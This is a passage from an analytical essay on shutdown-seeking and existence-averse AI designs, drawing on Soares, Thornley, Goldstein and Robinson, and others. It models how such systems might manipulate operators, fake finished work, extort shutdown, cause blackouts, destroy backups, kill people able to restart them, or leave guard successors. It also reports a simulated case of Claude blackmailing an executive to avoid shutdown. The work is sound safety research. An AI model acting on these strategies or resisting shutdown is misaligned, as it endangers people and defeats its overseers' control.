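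The correction term in utility indifference is meant to solve this by adjusting the payoff for shutdown to match the value of continuing to work. Soares and colleagues prove that until such a system learns whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, it acts exactly like a system that is certain nobody will.

That causes a problem when the system builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take a little extra effort. Skipping this effort gains the system 0.01 in work, but makes a future shutdown worse by 1,000 on the scale that measures proper shutdown. The correction subtracts whatever the system expects shutdown to be worth, so it cancels the loss of 1,000 and leaves the gain of 0.01. The system therefore skips the effort, and Theorem 6 proves that it would do so however small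 the gain and however large the loss. Soares and colleagues note that a version of the method by Armstrong avoids this failure, but still makes the system act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

Thornley's Second Theorem, which lies behind the similar result described earlier, needs only three conditions:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer;
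- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- its preferences are complete, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

If such an agent lacks a preference between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer that run. Improving the long run therefore gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and improving the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If a run can be short or long and can produce zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

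Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness and train agents to have preferential gaps. Another is to make the system dislike tampering with the button. Suppose it loses 2 whenever it tampers, whether or not anyone later presses the button, and loses nothing else by tampering. It then leaves the button alone for any shutdown payoff between 5 and 15, which is a much easier target. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained a system to dislike tampering strongly and generally enough, since it is hard to specify what counts as tampering and hard to check what a model has learned. That seems a fair worry about very capable systems, but the example shows that the width of the target depends on how much the system dislikes tampering, as well as on the mathematics of preference.

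These results also give no reason to expect a system that misses the target to resist shutdown rather than seek it. The coffee argument does, because most goals are easier to reach while the system is running. A system seeks shutdown only if something makes being off look better than the run it expects, such as a penalty for running, poor prospects or a final goal of being off.

### Staying on to collect the reward for shutting down

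Aiming for a system that seeks shutdown can also produce one that resists it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when a reward function rewards an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. This can happen when people teach an AI system by choosing between short clips of behaviour. They may choose a clip because it leads to a good outcome, while a standard learning method assumes that they liked what happened in the clip.

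Their main example has three states. The agent waits in the first, the start, where it gets no reward. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1, and then to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. Leaving the start is slow. Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred and the goal gives a reward of 20. Repeating this cycle then earns about 0.19 per step on average, the most the agent can get.

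If the learned reward wrongly gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1, staying on it appears to earn 1 per step, while going round appears to earn only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays where it is and actually earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit.

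Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder to reach a key. It received learned reward for getting close to the key, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Taking the key would have completed the level and ended the game, so the agent would have received no further reward.

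Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and it learns a reward function that also gives a small reward for each step towards shutdown. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting that reward. They describe this as a possible mechanism and have not tested it, but shutdown fits the conditions unusually well, because an agent that stays off can reach it only once.

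Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for every step it spends beside its off-button, 5 for pressing the button, and nothing afterwards. If it values each step 1% less than the one before, waiting forever is worth 10, so it never presses the button. If it values each step 10% less, waiting forever is worth only 1, so it presses the button at once. Patience usually makes an agent more useful, but in this case it keeps the agent from doing what its makers wanted.

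Marklund and colleagues describe such an agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, which doesn't seem quite right. The agent values being near the button, and it stays on because it can't be near the button while it is off. Its survival is a means to an end, like the coffee robot's, even though its makers were trying to get it to stop.

Rewarding the agent for being off could make it prefer shutdown again. If being off counted as 0.2 per step, the patient agent would value it at about 20, plus the 5 for pressing, well above the 10 it could get by waiting. An agent that is off can't collect rewards, so its training would have to credit the whole amount in advance. Kostrikov and colleagues tried crediting a lump sum like this with their imitation learners and found it much less stable than having the agent learn the value of the end state step by step.

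## Harm done in order to be shut down

A system that wants to be shut down and can do it itself has no obvious reason to hurt anyone. It also has no reason to do any work, so anyone who builds one for a purpose has to keep it from shutting itself down for a while. Goldstein and Robinson suggest doing this and offering shutdown as a reward for finished tasks. The system's quickest way to be shut down may then depend on what other people do.

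It could cause harm by any of these routes:

- manipulating its operators into switching it off;
- misbehaving, or threatening to, until they switch it off to make it stop;
- ending itself by some means that also damages other things.

All of this happens before the first shutdown, and so is separate from harm meant to prevent a restart.

### Manipulating the operators

A system that values shutdown too highly has an incentive to cause it, as the earlier payoff table illustrated. Soares and colleagues proved this. They add that not every act that makes shutdown more likely is manipulative. For example, a system that stops work to report a real fault in itself makes shutdown more likely without manipulating anyone.

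If shutdown is the reward for a task, the easiest deception may be to fake the task. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that was supposed to learn to pick up a simulated ball but instead learned to hover its hand in front of it, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had grasped the ball. A shutdown-seeking system with a research task could similarly hand over something that only looks like finished research. Its operators would switch it off as promised and might discover the problem much later. Any system rewarded according to human judgement has this incentive, but most of them will still be running when the deception is discovered.

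Manipulation can also be slow, because patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later, as Thornley showed. Take the agent that discovers facts, and suppose it has these two preferences:

- it would rather find 5 facts today and be shut down tomorrow than find 5 today and 3 tomorrow;
- it would rather find 5 today and 3 tomorrow than 6 today and 1 tomorrow.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it would rather find 5 facts today and be shut down tomorrow than find 6 today and 1 tomorrow. It will therefore give up a fact today to bring about its shutdown tomorrow. A very patient agent could spend months making its operators distrust it.

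A system with no wish to end may still do harm to get itself switched off. The utility-indifferent system described earlier built an arm to press its button whenever a coin landed tails. Soares and colleagues point out that if such a system can't reach the button, it may instead commit itself to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it, so that the programmers will press the button in those cases.

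### Misbehaving until someone pulls the plug

Suppose each day of running costs a system 1, and its operators will switch it off once it finishes a task that takes 100 days. Doing the task costs it 100. It could instead misbehave for 2 days, which has a 90% chance of getting it switched off. If that fails, it still has the task to do. The expected cost of misbehaving is:

2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12

The system misbehaves, and the task doesn't have to be long for this to happen. Misbehaving is the better option for the system whenever the task would take more than 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 days. If misbehaving worked only half the time, the threshold would still be only 4 days.

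The system also has to choose how badly to behave. Suppose worse behaviour takes longer to arrange but is more likely to work:

| What the system does | Days spent | Chance of shutdown | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Makes a nuisance of itself | 1 | 30% | 71 |
| Misbehaves seriously | 2 | 90% | 12 |
| Does grave harm | 3 | 99% | **4** |

The system chooses grave harm because its goals give no weight to the harm itself. It needs someone to remain alive and able to reach the switch, but it can still do a great deal of damage within that limit.

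Thorstad's point about agents with several goals applies here too. If the system also cared about people, it would count each kind of misbehaviour as a loss. It would do the task if that loss was more than 29 for being a nuisance, more than 88 for serious misbehaviour and more than 96 for grave harm. But Goldstein and Robinson propose a system whose *only* final goal is shutdown, because they think human values are hard to specify and shutdown is easy. They may be right about that, but such a system lacks this protection, so its surroundings alone have to make harm unattractive.

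### Why extortion suits this system

Any system that depends on people could try to extort things from them. Suppose one system threatens to blow up a building unless someone gives it $100 for a staple factory, and another threatens to do the same unless someone switches it off.

When a system threatens harm to get staples, people's natural response is to switch it off. The system can't pursue staples once it is off, so if it expects this response, it has a good reason not to make the threat. Shutdown doesn't deter a system that threatens harm in order to be shut down, because switching it off gives it what it asked for.

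The second threat is also easier to give in to. Someone who pays for the staple factory has to trust the system not to demand more later, whereas switching off the second system both meets its demand and removes the danger, as long as the danger depends on the system running. Operators who understand this will comply more readily, and a system that can predict their reasoning will expect its threat to work.

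By contrast, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports a threat made by a system trying to stay on. In a simulation, Anthropic's model Claude read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. An executive who gave in would still have a blackmailer running on their company's computers. To carry out the threat after a shutdown, Claude would have needed some way for messages revealing the affair to be sent without it.

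This asymmetry seems real, but it is partly reassuring, because a system that only wants to stop makes one demand, which people can usually meet in seconds, while a system that wants staples can always ask for more. The argument shows that threats from a system that wants to stop would be more frequent, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they would do more damage in total.

### Correcting the next version

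Goldstein and Robinson consider two versions of the manipulation objection: either the system will hurt people while trying to get switched off, so it isn't safe, or people will keep switching it off, so it isn't useful. Their answer to both is that a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. If a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers switch it off and change the next version so that it no longer benefits from doing this.

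A system that misbehaves *in order to* be shut down has to make sure that somebody notices, whereas a self-preserving system has good reason to hide its misbehavior, because discovery may lead to shutdown. When a commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* asked whether the AI would "bully the operators", a reply called this a relatively benign failure for much the same reason, since people could just try again. But the reply also allowed that the system might fail catastrophically on the first try.

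The chance of catastrophe matters more as designers try more versions. If each new version has a 2% chance of doing something irreversible before anyone switches it off, the chance that at least one of 50 versions does so is about 64%. For a system that makes pictures, the chance is presumably close to zero. If a system that can break into a power grid causes a catastrophe the first time it fails, designers can't learn much from that failure.

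Manipulation is also much harder to notice than bullying. If the system convinces its operators that it has a dangerous fault, they will think they switched it off for a good reason. Correcting the failures people notice may favour the ones they don't. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a ratchet. In its example, developers catch an AI called Alex hiding flaws in its work and train it not to. The training makes Alex better at avoiding detection, and after enough rounds the developers stop seeing any misbehaviour. Alex wants reward rather than shutdown, but the same could happen to a system that learns that disturbing pictures no longer get it switched off but a convincing fake fault does.

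### Making the shutdown slow

Designers could also change what the system gets for misbehaving. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the system's computing power until it is almost off, but not quite. It would have too little left to go on manipulating anyone or to hurry things along. Suppose this lasts 150 days, and the system minds each of them as much as an ordinary day. Misbehaving now costs:

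2 + 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 100 = 147

The task still costs 100, so the system does the task. Any slow shutdown longer than about 98 days would be enough.

Simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) provide some support for penalizing unwanted acts. The simulated agent makes cars and has a shutdown button. If its ordinary reward gives it a separate reason to press or disable the button, a correction that makes it indifferent to shutdown doesn't remove that reason. Making the act reduce the number of cars does suppress the act. In the simulation, though, the designers knew which acts they had to penalize.

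How well this works on a shutdown-seeking system depends on how much the system dislikes being nearly off. If it dislikes a slow day only a tenth as much as an ordinary one, perhaps because it is using so little computing power, the 150 days count as 15. The total penalty for misbehaving is then 25.5, and the system again prefers to misbehave. The operators would need a slow shutdown of about 978 days to deter it.

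A system that wants to be shut down eventually, and doesn't care when, is even harder to deter. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that its operators will switch it off after the task, as they promised, and a 90% chance that they will switch it off if it misbehaves. If it misbehaves first and does the task only if that fails to get it shut down, its chance of shutdown rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 99.5%. Making the shutdown slower doesn't deter this system, because it still gets shut down in the end. This is a problem for Goldstein and Robinson, who propose a system whose final goal is shutdown, because a slow shutdown deters such a system only if it also dislikes waiting.

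The threat of a slow shutdown must also be believable. Operators whose system has just hurt people will be tempted to cut the power completely. In the example, the threat works only if the system thinks there is at least a 65% chance that they will complete the 150-day shutdown, assuming they would otherwise switch it off at once. A very capable system could make the slow shutdown harder to complete by setting something dangerous in motion beforehand that reducing its computing power would not stop. It could then offer to explain how to stop the danger in return for a quick shutdown.

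Being more persuasive isn't enough to make misbehaviour worthwhile for the system. Even if misbehaving took one day and always worked, the system would still wait 151 days to be shut down. But operators impose the slow shutdown only for what they recognise as misbehaviour. If the system can spend 10 days faking a hardware fault, with an 80% chance of an ordinary quick shutdown, its expected wait is 30 days. Soares and colleagues make the general version of this objection to penalties for deception. They think such penalties would push a system to search for strange ways of influencing people that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They would rather not build a system that conducts such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

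Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to design good surroundings for a superintelligent agent, though they doubt that anyone could easily show this. They also suggest that already vetted shutdown-seeking systems could help design the surroundings for new ones. But if the vetted systems are also working for their own shutdown, they have the same reason to hand over a design that only looks finished.

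### Giving the system what it wants

A simpler reply is that people should comply. Goldstein and Robinson note, following a reviewer, that if people see an AI trying to disempower humanity so that it can shut down, they can let it shut down immediately. No similar offer would satisfy a system that wanted to turn the planet into staples. People could also promise in advance to switch off any system that makes a plausible threat, so that it never needs to carry the threat out.

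This is probably the best of the replies for limiting harm, but it is the opposite of a slow shutdown. Operators can shut the system down quickly when it misbehaves, or they can make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down, but they can't do both in response to the same act. If a threat always gets the system shut down in an hour, the system will never finish a task that takes longer than that.

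A system that shut itself down would be safe but useless, and people probably wouldn't accept that. Conitzer worries that developers would keep turning the system back on, making shutdown a little harder each time, until it did the job they wanted. Each change would also mean that the system had to cause more trouble before anyone let it stop. A promise to let it shut down therefore depends on developers being willing to give up its work, and competition between companies is a reason to doubt that they would be.

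Shutting the system down as it wants may also come too late to prevent harm. A system that gets better results from harm than from threats has no reason to warn anyone, and if it controls something people depend on, switching it off suddenly may itself be harmful. Both problems are worse when the system is very capable.

There might be an easier way to comply. The post on satiating AI preferences proposes satisfying AIs' unintended preferences when this is easy to do, as long as developers don't catch the AIs undermining human control. Its main example is reward, which an AI can receive and then carry on working. Shutdown ends the work, but if the system only minds the length of *this run*, its operators could divide the 100-day task into 50 two-day runs and end each one on time. The system's disutility is 2 for doing two days' work and 2 + 0.1 × 2, or 2.2, for misbehaving, so each run does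 its share. This fails if the system also minds the runs that come after it, because dividing the work then gives it nothing.

Any such bargain works only if the system believes that people will keep their side. According to the post, AIs have trouble verifying this because developers control so much of what they see. The problem is worse when the promise is shutdown rather than reward, since a run that has been shut down can't tell the others that the promise was kept. The post also acknowledges that satisfying AIs' easily met preferences stops being a reliable safeguard once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

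### Damage from the means of ending

A system that wants to be shut down may harm others in the process without ever making a threat, so complying with threats would not prevent this harm. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI with access to a bomb, which might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. A commenter on the Meeseeks post imagined a superintelligence that writes an extremely infectious death-cult idea to make its operators destroy it. The operators could then spread the idea to others. The same commenter thought the superintelligence might build a second AI to destroy it, and nobody would know what the second AI would do next.

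These examples are far-fetched, but the incentive behind them is ordinary. Suppose the off-button is locked until the system finishes a 100-day task, but the system could black out the region that powers its data centre in 10 days. It would choose the blackout, without wishing anyone harm. If it could reach the button in one day, it would choose the button. Much of the danger therefore comes from the lock that makes the system useful, and a designer can reduce that danger by making sure the easiest way to be shut down is harmless.

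Conitzer applies the same thought to manipulation. If a system can't get out of its enclosure but can manipulate people, the enclosure is too strong, and its designers should add an easy exit for any system with that ability. The later discussion of tripwire designs covers how they might do this. If it worked for every dangerous ability, the most capable systems would be the least worrying in this respect, because they would leave at once. The harm would come from systems able to frighten people but unable to reach the switch. Conitzer doubts that designers would get every such judgement right.

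A harmless way to shut down may still not prevent harm if the system cares about small differences in reliability. Conitzer suggests that the system's goal should include shutting down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. Otherwise, the system might delay shutting down while it changed the world to make its shutdown, or a backup plan, more likely to succeed. Research on limiting an AI's side effects might help, but Conitzer recognises that "gracefully" is as hard to specify precisely as other goals are.

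Goldstein and Robinson consider a system that might want to disempower humanity before attempting shutdown, because it fears that people would stop it from trying again if it failed. They reply that this would usually be riskier than trying at once, since people may defeat the system and then prevent the shutdown. Suppose an immediate attempt has a 95% chance of working, and an attempt after overpowering people is certain to work. The system does better to try at once if its chance of overpowering people is 60%, but to overpower them first if that chance is 99%. The reply is therefore sound for a system that people could probably beat, but it doesn't address the systems they couldn't beat, which were the objection's main concern.

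## Harm to people who could turn the system back on

People who can switch a system off can usually switch it on again. If the system wants to avoid being run again, shutdown alone isn't enough, because its operators could restart it. It may then have a reason to disable or kill them before it shuts down.

Commenters on AI safety forums have raised this worry several times. One expected that a system wanting permanent shutdown would disempower humanity first, since people might otherwise revive it. Another suggested that such a system might start a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to restart, repair or power it. *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an early version in which an AI sets up a second agent that takes over all the matter in the universe to rule out the remote chance that something reactivates the AI by accident.

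The argument has five premises:

1. The system counts later runs as a loss, as well as the present one.
2. It thinks there is some chance that someone will run it again.
3. It can lower that chance by acting against the people who hold its weights, its hardware or the know-how to rebuild it.
4. What it expects to gain by doing so exceeds the cost and the risk.
5. None of its other goals or constraints stops it.

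If all five are true, the system will act against those people. People disagree about how often all five are true of the same system. A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* thought they almost always would be, except in a completely short-sighted system. Goldstein and Robinson expect the opposite, at least for a system that wants to be off permanently, because they think such a system has less reason than others to take precautions. Both predictions are too general, because the answer depends on quantities that vary widely between systems.

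### Whether the system minds later runs

Much of the formal work on shutdown leaves this question out because it assumes that shutdown is permanent. Martin and colleagues, for example, model death as a permanent zero-reward state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly models shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can't leave once it has entered them. An agent in such a model has no restart to prevent, so proofs that it won't resist shutdown don't carry over to a program that can be restarted from saved weights.

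The likely training of a shutdown-seeking system gives some reason to doubt that it would mind being run again. Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the system a large reward each time it presses the button. Each press would end one episode and another would soon begin, so the system would go through thousands of restarts without losing any reward. A dislike of later runs would have to come from somewhere else, such as the human writing about death that a language model learns from.

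This is a good objection to the first premise, but it would be hard to confirm. During training, a system will press the button whether or not it minds being run again later. The difference would show only when the system could act to prevent a restart, and testing it in that situation would be dangerous.

The Meeseeks post relies on the system's wish to shut down staying narrow. It proposes raising the system's abilities slowly, so that the system becomes able to shut itself down, and does so, before the wish has generalised very far. That might work for the first shutdown, but it offers less protection if people then restart the system with the same abilities and a stronger lock.

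### How likely a restart looks

Proposals for shutdown-seeking systems often treat a restart as an option. The Meeseeks post tells operators that they can always turn a system back on if they think it was wrong to turn itself off, although they should think hard before restarting one that has passed a tripwire. Conitzer thinks a restart might make sense after people have studied what happened and learned enough to feel comfortable. A system that had read either text would have reason to expect a restart.

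Being restarted also gives a system evidence that it may be restarted again. Slime Mold Time Mold otherwise think that a machine that wants to die is safe, but they concede that if people wake a sleeping machine, it may have "second thoughts about letting us live to wake it a second time". Suppose a system thinks there is a 90% chance that its operators are cautious and a 10% chance that they are careless. Cautious operators would have a 1% chance of restarting it after a shutdown, and careless ones a 50% chance. Before its first shutdown, the system puts the chance of a restart at about 6%. If it is then restarted, it will conclude that its operators are probably careless and put the chance of another restart at about 43%.

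Operators could erase a system's memory of its first run, but if it knows it came from stored weights, it still knows that somebody runs them. For a commercial model, further runs are almost certain, since its owner starts new ones all day. If such a model minded every run of its weights, ending one conversation would make almost no difference to it, and it would have to stop all the runs.

### Who would have to be stopped

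A restart needs the weights, a working computer with power, and a person or program to start it. To prevent one, the system only has to remove one of these, and the people aren't the obvious choice. If there is only one copy of the weights, deleting it would be enough.

A system could also keep people from restarting it by deceiving them, which doesn't require killing anyone. Conitzer considers having people read an AI's work only after shutting it down, and worries that the AI might write its answers to trick them into reactivating it. An existence-averse system could instead deliberately leave work so poor that nobody would bother to restart it, or leave a false report of a dangerous fault.

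Copies make these milder methods less effective. Suppose a company keeps ten backups and will restore the system from any one that survives. If the system has a 90% chance of destroying each backup, it has a 35% chance of destroying them all. With 100 backups, that chance falls to about 0.003%.

When separate people hold copies of the weights, a system that does not want to exist benefits from each person it stops, even if it can't reach everyone. For example, if 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of running their copy, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Stopping 90 of them would reduce it to about 10%.

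Backups and copies give the system more reason to prevent a restart, but they also make it harder to do so by deleting files one at a time. That leaves methods that work on every copy at once, such as destroying the power supply or the computers, or killing the people who could restart it. If there is only one copy, a few operators are at risk. If the developer has published the weights, the risk extends to anyone with a computer that can run them, including people who have never heard of the system. If the system also does not want a rebuilt copy to exist, anyone who knows how to train one is at risk too.

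This explains why the scenarios on the forums so quickly involve all of humanity. It doesn't make them likely, because killing or disarming everyone takes far more power than wiping a disk. Having many copies of a system therefore makes people safer if the system is weaker, but puts more people in danger if it is very strong.

### When prevention is worth the trouble

Whether the system acts depends on how the restart it expects compares with the cost of preventing it. Suppose each day of running costs the system 1. If it ends at once, there is a chance *r* that someone will later run it for *D* days, so it expects a loss of:

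*r* × *D*

It could instead spend *t* days trying to prevent a restart, with a probability *s* of success. If it fails, its operators keep it running for another *F* days and then end it for good. Its expected loss is then:

*t* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

The system tries to prevent a restart if the first number is larger than the second.

Operators might respond to a failed attempt more gently, by simply shutting the system down, as Goldstein and Robinson suggest. If the risk of a restart is the same as before, the system's expected loss from trying is *t* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × *D*, which is less than *r* × *D* whenever:

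*s* × *r* × *D* > *t*

Suppose prevention takes 30 days and works half the time, and that operators who respond harshly keep the system running for 100 more days. The table compares three levels of expected loss from a restart:

| Expected loss if it ends at once (*r* × *D*) | Loss if it tries, with harsh operators | Loss if it tries, with lenient operators | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
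| 10 | 80 | 35 | Ends at once |
| 70 | 80 | 65 | Tries only if operators are lenient |
| 5,000 | 80 | 2,530 | Tries in both cases |

The first row could describe a 1% chance of a 1,000-day run, and the second a 7% chance of the same run. The third could describe a 1% chance that a company will run 5,000 copies for 100 days, if the system minds each copy's running as much as its own. The size of the aversion therefore depends heavily on whether it extends to other copies. A system that cares only about its own line of memory would usually be in one of the first two rows.

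Being restarted can also move a system from one row to another. If the system that doubted its operators expects any restart to last 1,000 days, its expected loss is 59 before its first shutdown and about 425 after someone turns it back on. With lenient operators, it tries to prevent a restart whenever its expected loss is above 60, so it would not do so before the first shutdown but would before the second.

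The system in the middle row could have stopped by itself, but it stayed on to prevent a restart. If its operators respond leniently to a failed attempt, by only shutting it down, it loses 30 days compared with not trying, which is too little to deter it. A harsher response makes it lose another 100 days, which is enough to change its decision.

Operators could respond in other ways, and the one that sounds most generous encourages the most attempts:

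| What operators do after a failed attempt | The system tries if *r* × *D* is above |
|---|---|
| Shut it down at once and make a restart impossible | 30 |
| Shut it down at once, with the same risk of a restart | 60 |
| Run it for 100 more days, then end it for good | 80 |
| Run it for 100 more days, then shut it down with the same risk of a restart | 160 |

In the first row, the system gets what it wanted whether or not its attempt succeeds. But even the harshest of these responses doesn't deter a system that expects a loss of 5,000. To deter it, operators would have to threaten to keep it running for more than 4,940 days, or about 13 and a half years, and then leave the risk of a restart in place. Operators shouldn't want to run a system for that long after it has tried to kill them, and the system would presumably know that.

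At this level, the system will also make attempts that are very unlikely to succeed. With lenient operators, it will try even with a 1% chance of success, because the expected gain is 50 (1% of 5,000) and it loses only 30 by trying. People who are confident they can defeat the system therefore can't be equally confident that it won't try. A better approach is to reduce the expected loss from a restart before the system has done anything.

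Impatience can lead a system to shut down at once rather than stay on to prevent a restart. Suppose it cares about each day 1% less than the day before. A 1,000-day run that is certain to begin in a year then counts as a loss of only about 2.6, whereas the next 30 days count as about 26, so the system ends at once. It still cares almost as much about next week as about today, which makes this a counterexample to the claim that only complete short-sightedness would keep people safe. But if the same run began in a week, it would count as about 93, and prevention could be worthwhile again.

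### Precautions without an end

The model so far describes a system that minds each day of running. Goldstein and Robinson consider whether a system whose only final goal is shutdown would take extreme measures to secure it. They call such measures entrenchment, and think that they arise when an agent:

- maximises expected utility;
- gives every possible event some probability above zero, so that it is never completely certain of success;
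- gets utility only from reaching at least its goal, and so loses nothing by overshooting.

Such an agent would always have a reason to do more, like Bostrom's system that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. It would eventually use so many resources that it came into conflict with people.

Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown differs from other goals because a system that achieves it can't take any further precautions. A paperclip maker can go on checking its work after it has made the paperclips, but a system that wants to be shut down has to take all its precautions beforehand. They also argue, as described earlier, that attempting shutdown immediately is usually less risky than overpowering people first.

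Both replies work well for a system that wants to be off at least once. If its goal is for its computing use to fall below a threshold, it reaches that goal as soon as the power drops. A restart the next morning doesn't undo that, so the system has no reason to care who holds its weights.

They work much less well for a system that wants to be off for good. Its success depends on what people do after it shuts down, so it has to take precautions against a restart while it is still running. In the earlier example, an immediate attempt had a 95% chance of working. If there is also a 20% chance that someone will restart the system, that attempt has only a 76% chance of keeping it off for good. Overpowering people first then becomes worthwhile if its chance of success is above 76%, instead of 95%.

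A system that cares only about whether it stays off in the end also has no reason to hurry. Suppose the chance of a restart is just 0.1%. If the system shuts down at once, it has a 99.9% chance of staying off. If it first tries to prevent a restart, with a 50% chance of success, and lenient operators leave the risk at 0.1% after a failed attempt, it has a 99.95% chance. It will therefore try, even if the attempt takes 30 years. The existence-averse system would shut down at once in the same situation unless it expected the later run to be enormously long. Its dislike of running makes it hurry, which limits the precautions it takes.

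The difference is clearest when each day of precautions helps less than the one before. Suppose a restart would last 1,000 days and has a 10% chance of happening, and each day of precautions halves that chance. A system that minds each day of running stops after six days, because a seventh would spare it less than one expected day of running. A system that only wants to be off for good always gains something from one more day. If it always acted on that reasoning, it would never shut down, and so would fail completely. A sensible system would stop at some point, but its goal doesn't determine when.

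Soares and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a different setting when they considered requiring a system to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs". They rejected the idea because the system would waste valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

Arbital proposes a strict test for this kind of problem: a goal passes if a generally intelligent agent with that goal would harmlessly switch itself off even if it could bring about any other outcome directly. In the model above, prevention would then take no time and always work, so an existence-averse system fails whenever it thinks a restart is possible. Its good behaviour in the first row of the table depends on its limited abilities.

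A commenter on the Arbital entry suggested a goal with a cut-off, so that the system is satisfied once the chance that it carries out its shutdown action is greater than 99.999%. The system would then have no reason to take endless precautions, since raising the chance further would add nothing. A similar cut-off for the risk of a restart would help only if the risk was already below it. A system that thought there was a 5% chance of a restart would still have a reason to lower it, and the last few thousandths of a percent needed to reach the cut-off might be the hardest to achieve.

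### Leaving a guard behind

A system can't take precautions after it is off, but something it has built can. One commenter on the Meeseeks post argued that the system's best strategy would be to create a successor that kills all the humans, and then shut itself down. Another thought the system would leave a copy of itself behind for the same purpose. Conitzer also warns that an AI might release other powerful AIs before shutting down, for example to make sure its shutdown has succeeded.

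This weakens Goldstein and Robinson's point that a successful shutdown ends all precautions, because a guard can continue them afterward. Prevention also takes less time, since the system has to stay on only long enough to build the guard. If building it takes 3 days instead of the 30 in the table, and still works half the time, a system with lenient operators will attempt prevention whenever it expects a loss of more than 6.

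A copy would make a poor guard, though. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that copies of a machine that wants to die will want to die too. If a copy objects only to its own running, it has no reason to keep running for the sake of the original. If it objects to any copy running, then 1,000 days of guard duty is a loss of 1,000, far more than the expected loss of 70 it would prevent.

The guard therefore has to be a system that doesn't mind running. It also has to protect itself, because it can't prevent the original system from being restarted if somebody switches the guard off. People would then face an ordinary self-preserving system that resists shutdown, even though the system that built it wanted only to stop.

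Building a guard is also risky for the original system. Unlike a helper that finishes a task, a guard has to work as intended after the original is off and can no longer correct it. This gives the system a stronger reason for the caution that Goldstein and Robinson expect it to show when building other AIs. A guard with a slightly wrong goal might find the original useful and turn it back on.

Suppose the system expects a loss of 70 from a restart. A guard would take 5 days to build and would prevent nine restarts out of ten, but there is a 5% chance that it goes wrong and runs the original for 10,000 days. The expected loss with a guard is:

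5 + 7 + 500 = 512

The system does better without a guard. But if the chance of the guard going wrong is only 0.1%, the last term falls to 10 and the total to 22, so the system builds it. Caution about building other AIs therefore protects people only from systems that aren't very good at building them. A simple program that searches for backups and wipes them would avoid most of the risk of a guard going wrong, and would be less dangerous to people.

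The Meeseeks post accepts that the safeguard would have failed if the system left behind successors that killed people, but questions whether this is likely. Designers could try to define shutdown so that it excludes leaving such successors. Yudkowsky asks for safe suspension to disk, which also rules out a hidden copy that takes over all matter to keep the original off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests counting a system as safely shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, but acknowledges that this may be hard to measure in practice. An agent that writes software, sends emails and hires contractors leaves many things running when it stops, and it isn't obvious which of them count as subagents.

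Designers and an existence-averse system also want different kinds of shutdown. Yudkowsky's safe suspension leaves the system on a disk, and Arbital's version also preserves its log files. This helps people learn what went wrong, but it also leaves the system ready to be run again.

### What else the system cares about

The final premise is that nothing else in the system's goals stops it from harming people. Thorstad's objection to the standard argument for self-preservation also applies here. A system can have a reason to prevent a restart without having reason, all things considered, to kill the people who could cause one.

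The more the system expects to gain by trying to prevent a restart, the more it would have to care about people to avoid harming them. With lenient operators and an expected loss of 70, trying saves the system only 5, so it would end at once if it counted the harm to people as a loss of more than 5. With an expected loss of 5,000, trying saves it 2,470, so it would have to count the harm as a loss of more than 2,470 to end at once. If each extra copy adds to the system's aversion to existing while its concern for people stays the same, the aversion will outweigh the concern once there are enough copies.

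An absolute rule against harming people would avoid this problem if it held under pressure, but it may not. *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026) describes a study in which turning up that signal overrode models' safeguards and made them delete a user's family photos. The study doesn't show that AI can suffer.

The last premise is probably weakest for a general-purpose model that has learned many values and happens to dislike running. It is strongest for the system that Goldstein and Robinson recommend, which has no other goals to weigh against a reason to harm people. Such a system would be safe only if it didn't mind being restarted, or if the people around it ensured that it would gain very little by preventing a restart.

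### Deleting the weights and promising not to use them

Deleting the weights is the most direct way to make that gain small. If deletion reduced the chance of a restart from 7% to 0.7%, the expected loss in the middle row of the table would fall from 70 to 7, and the system would end at once regardless of how its operators responded to a failed attempt. Deletion also leaves fewer people at risk, since people without the weights can't run them.

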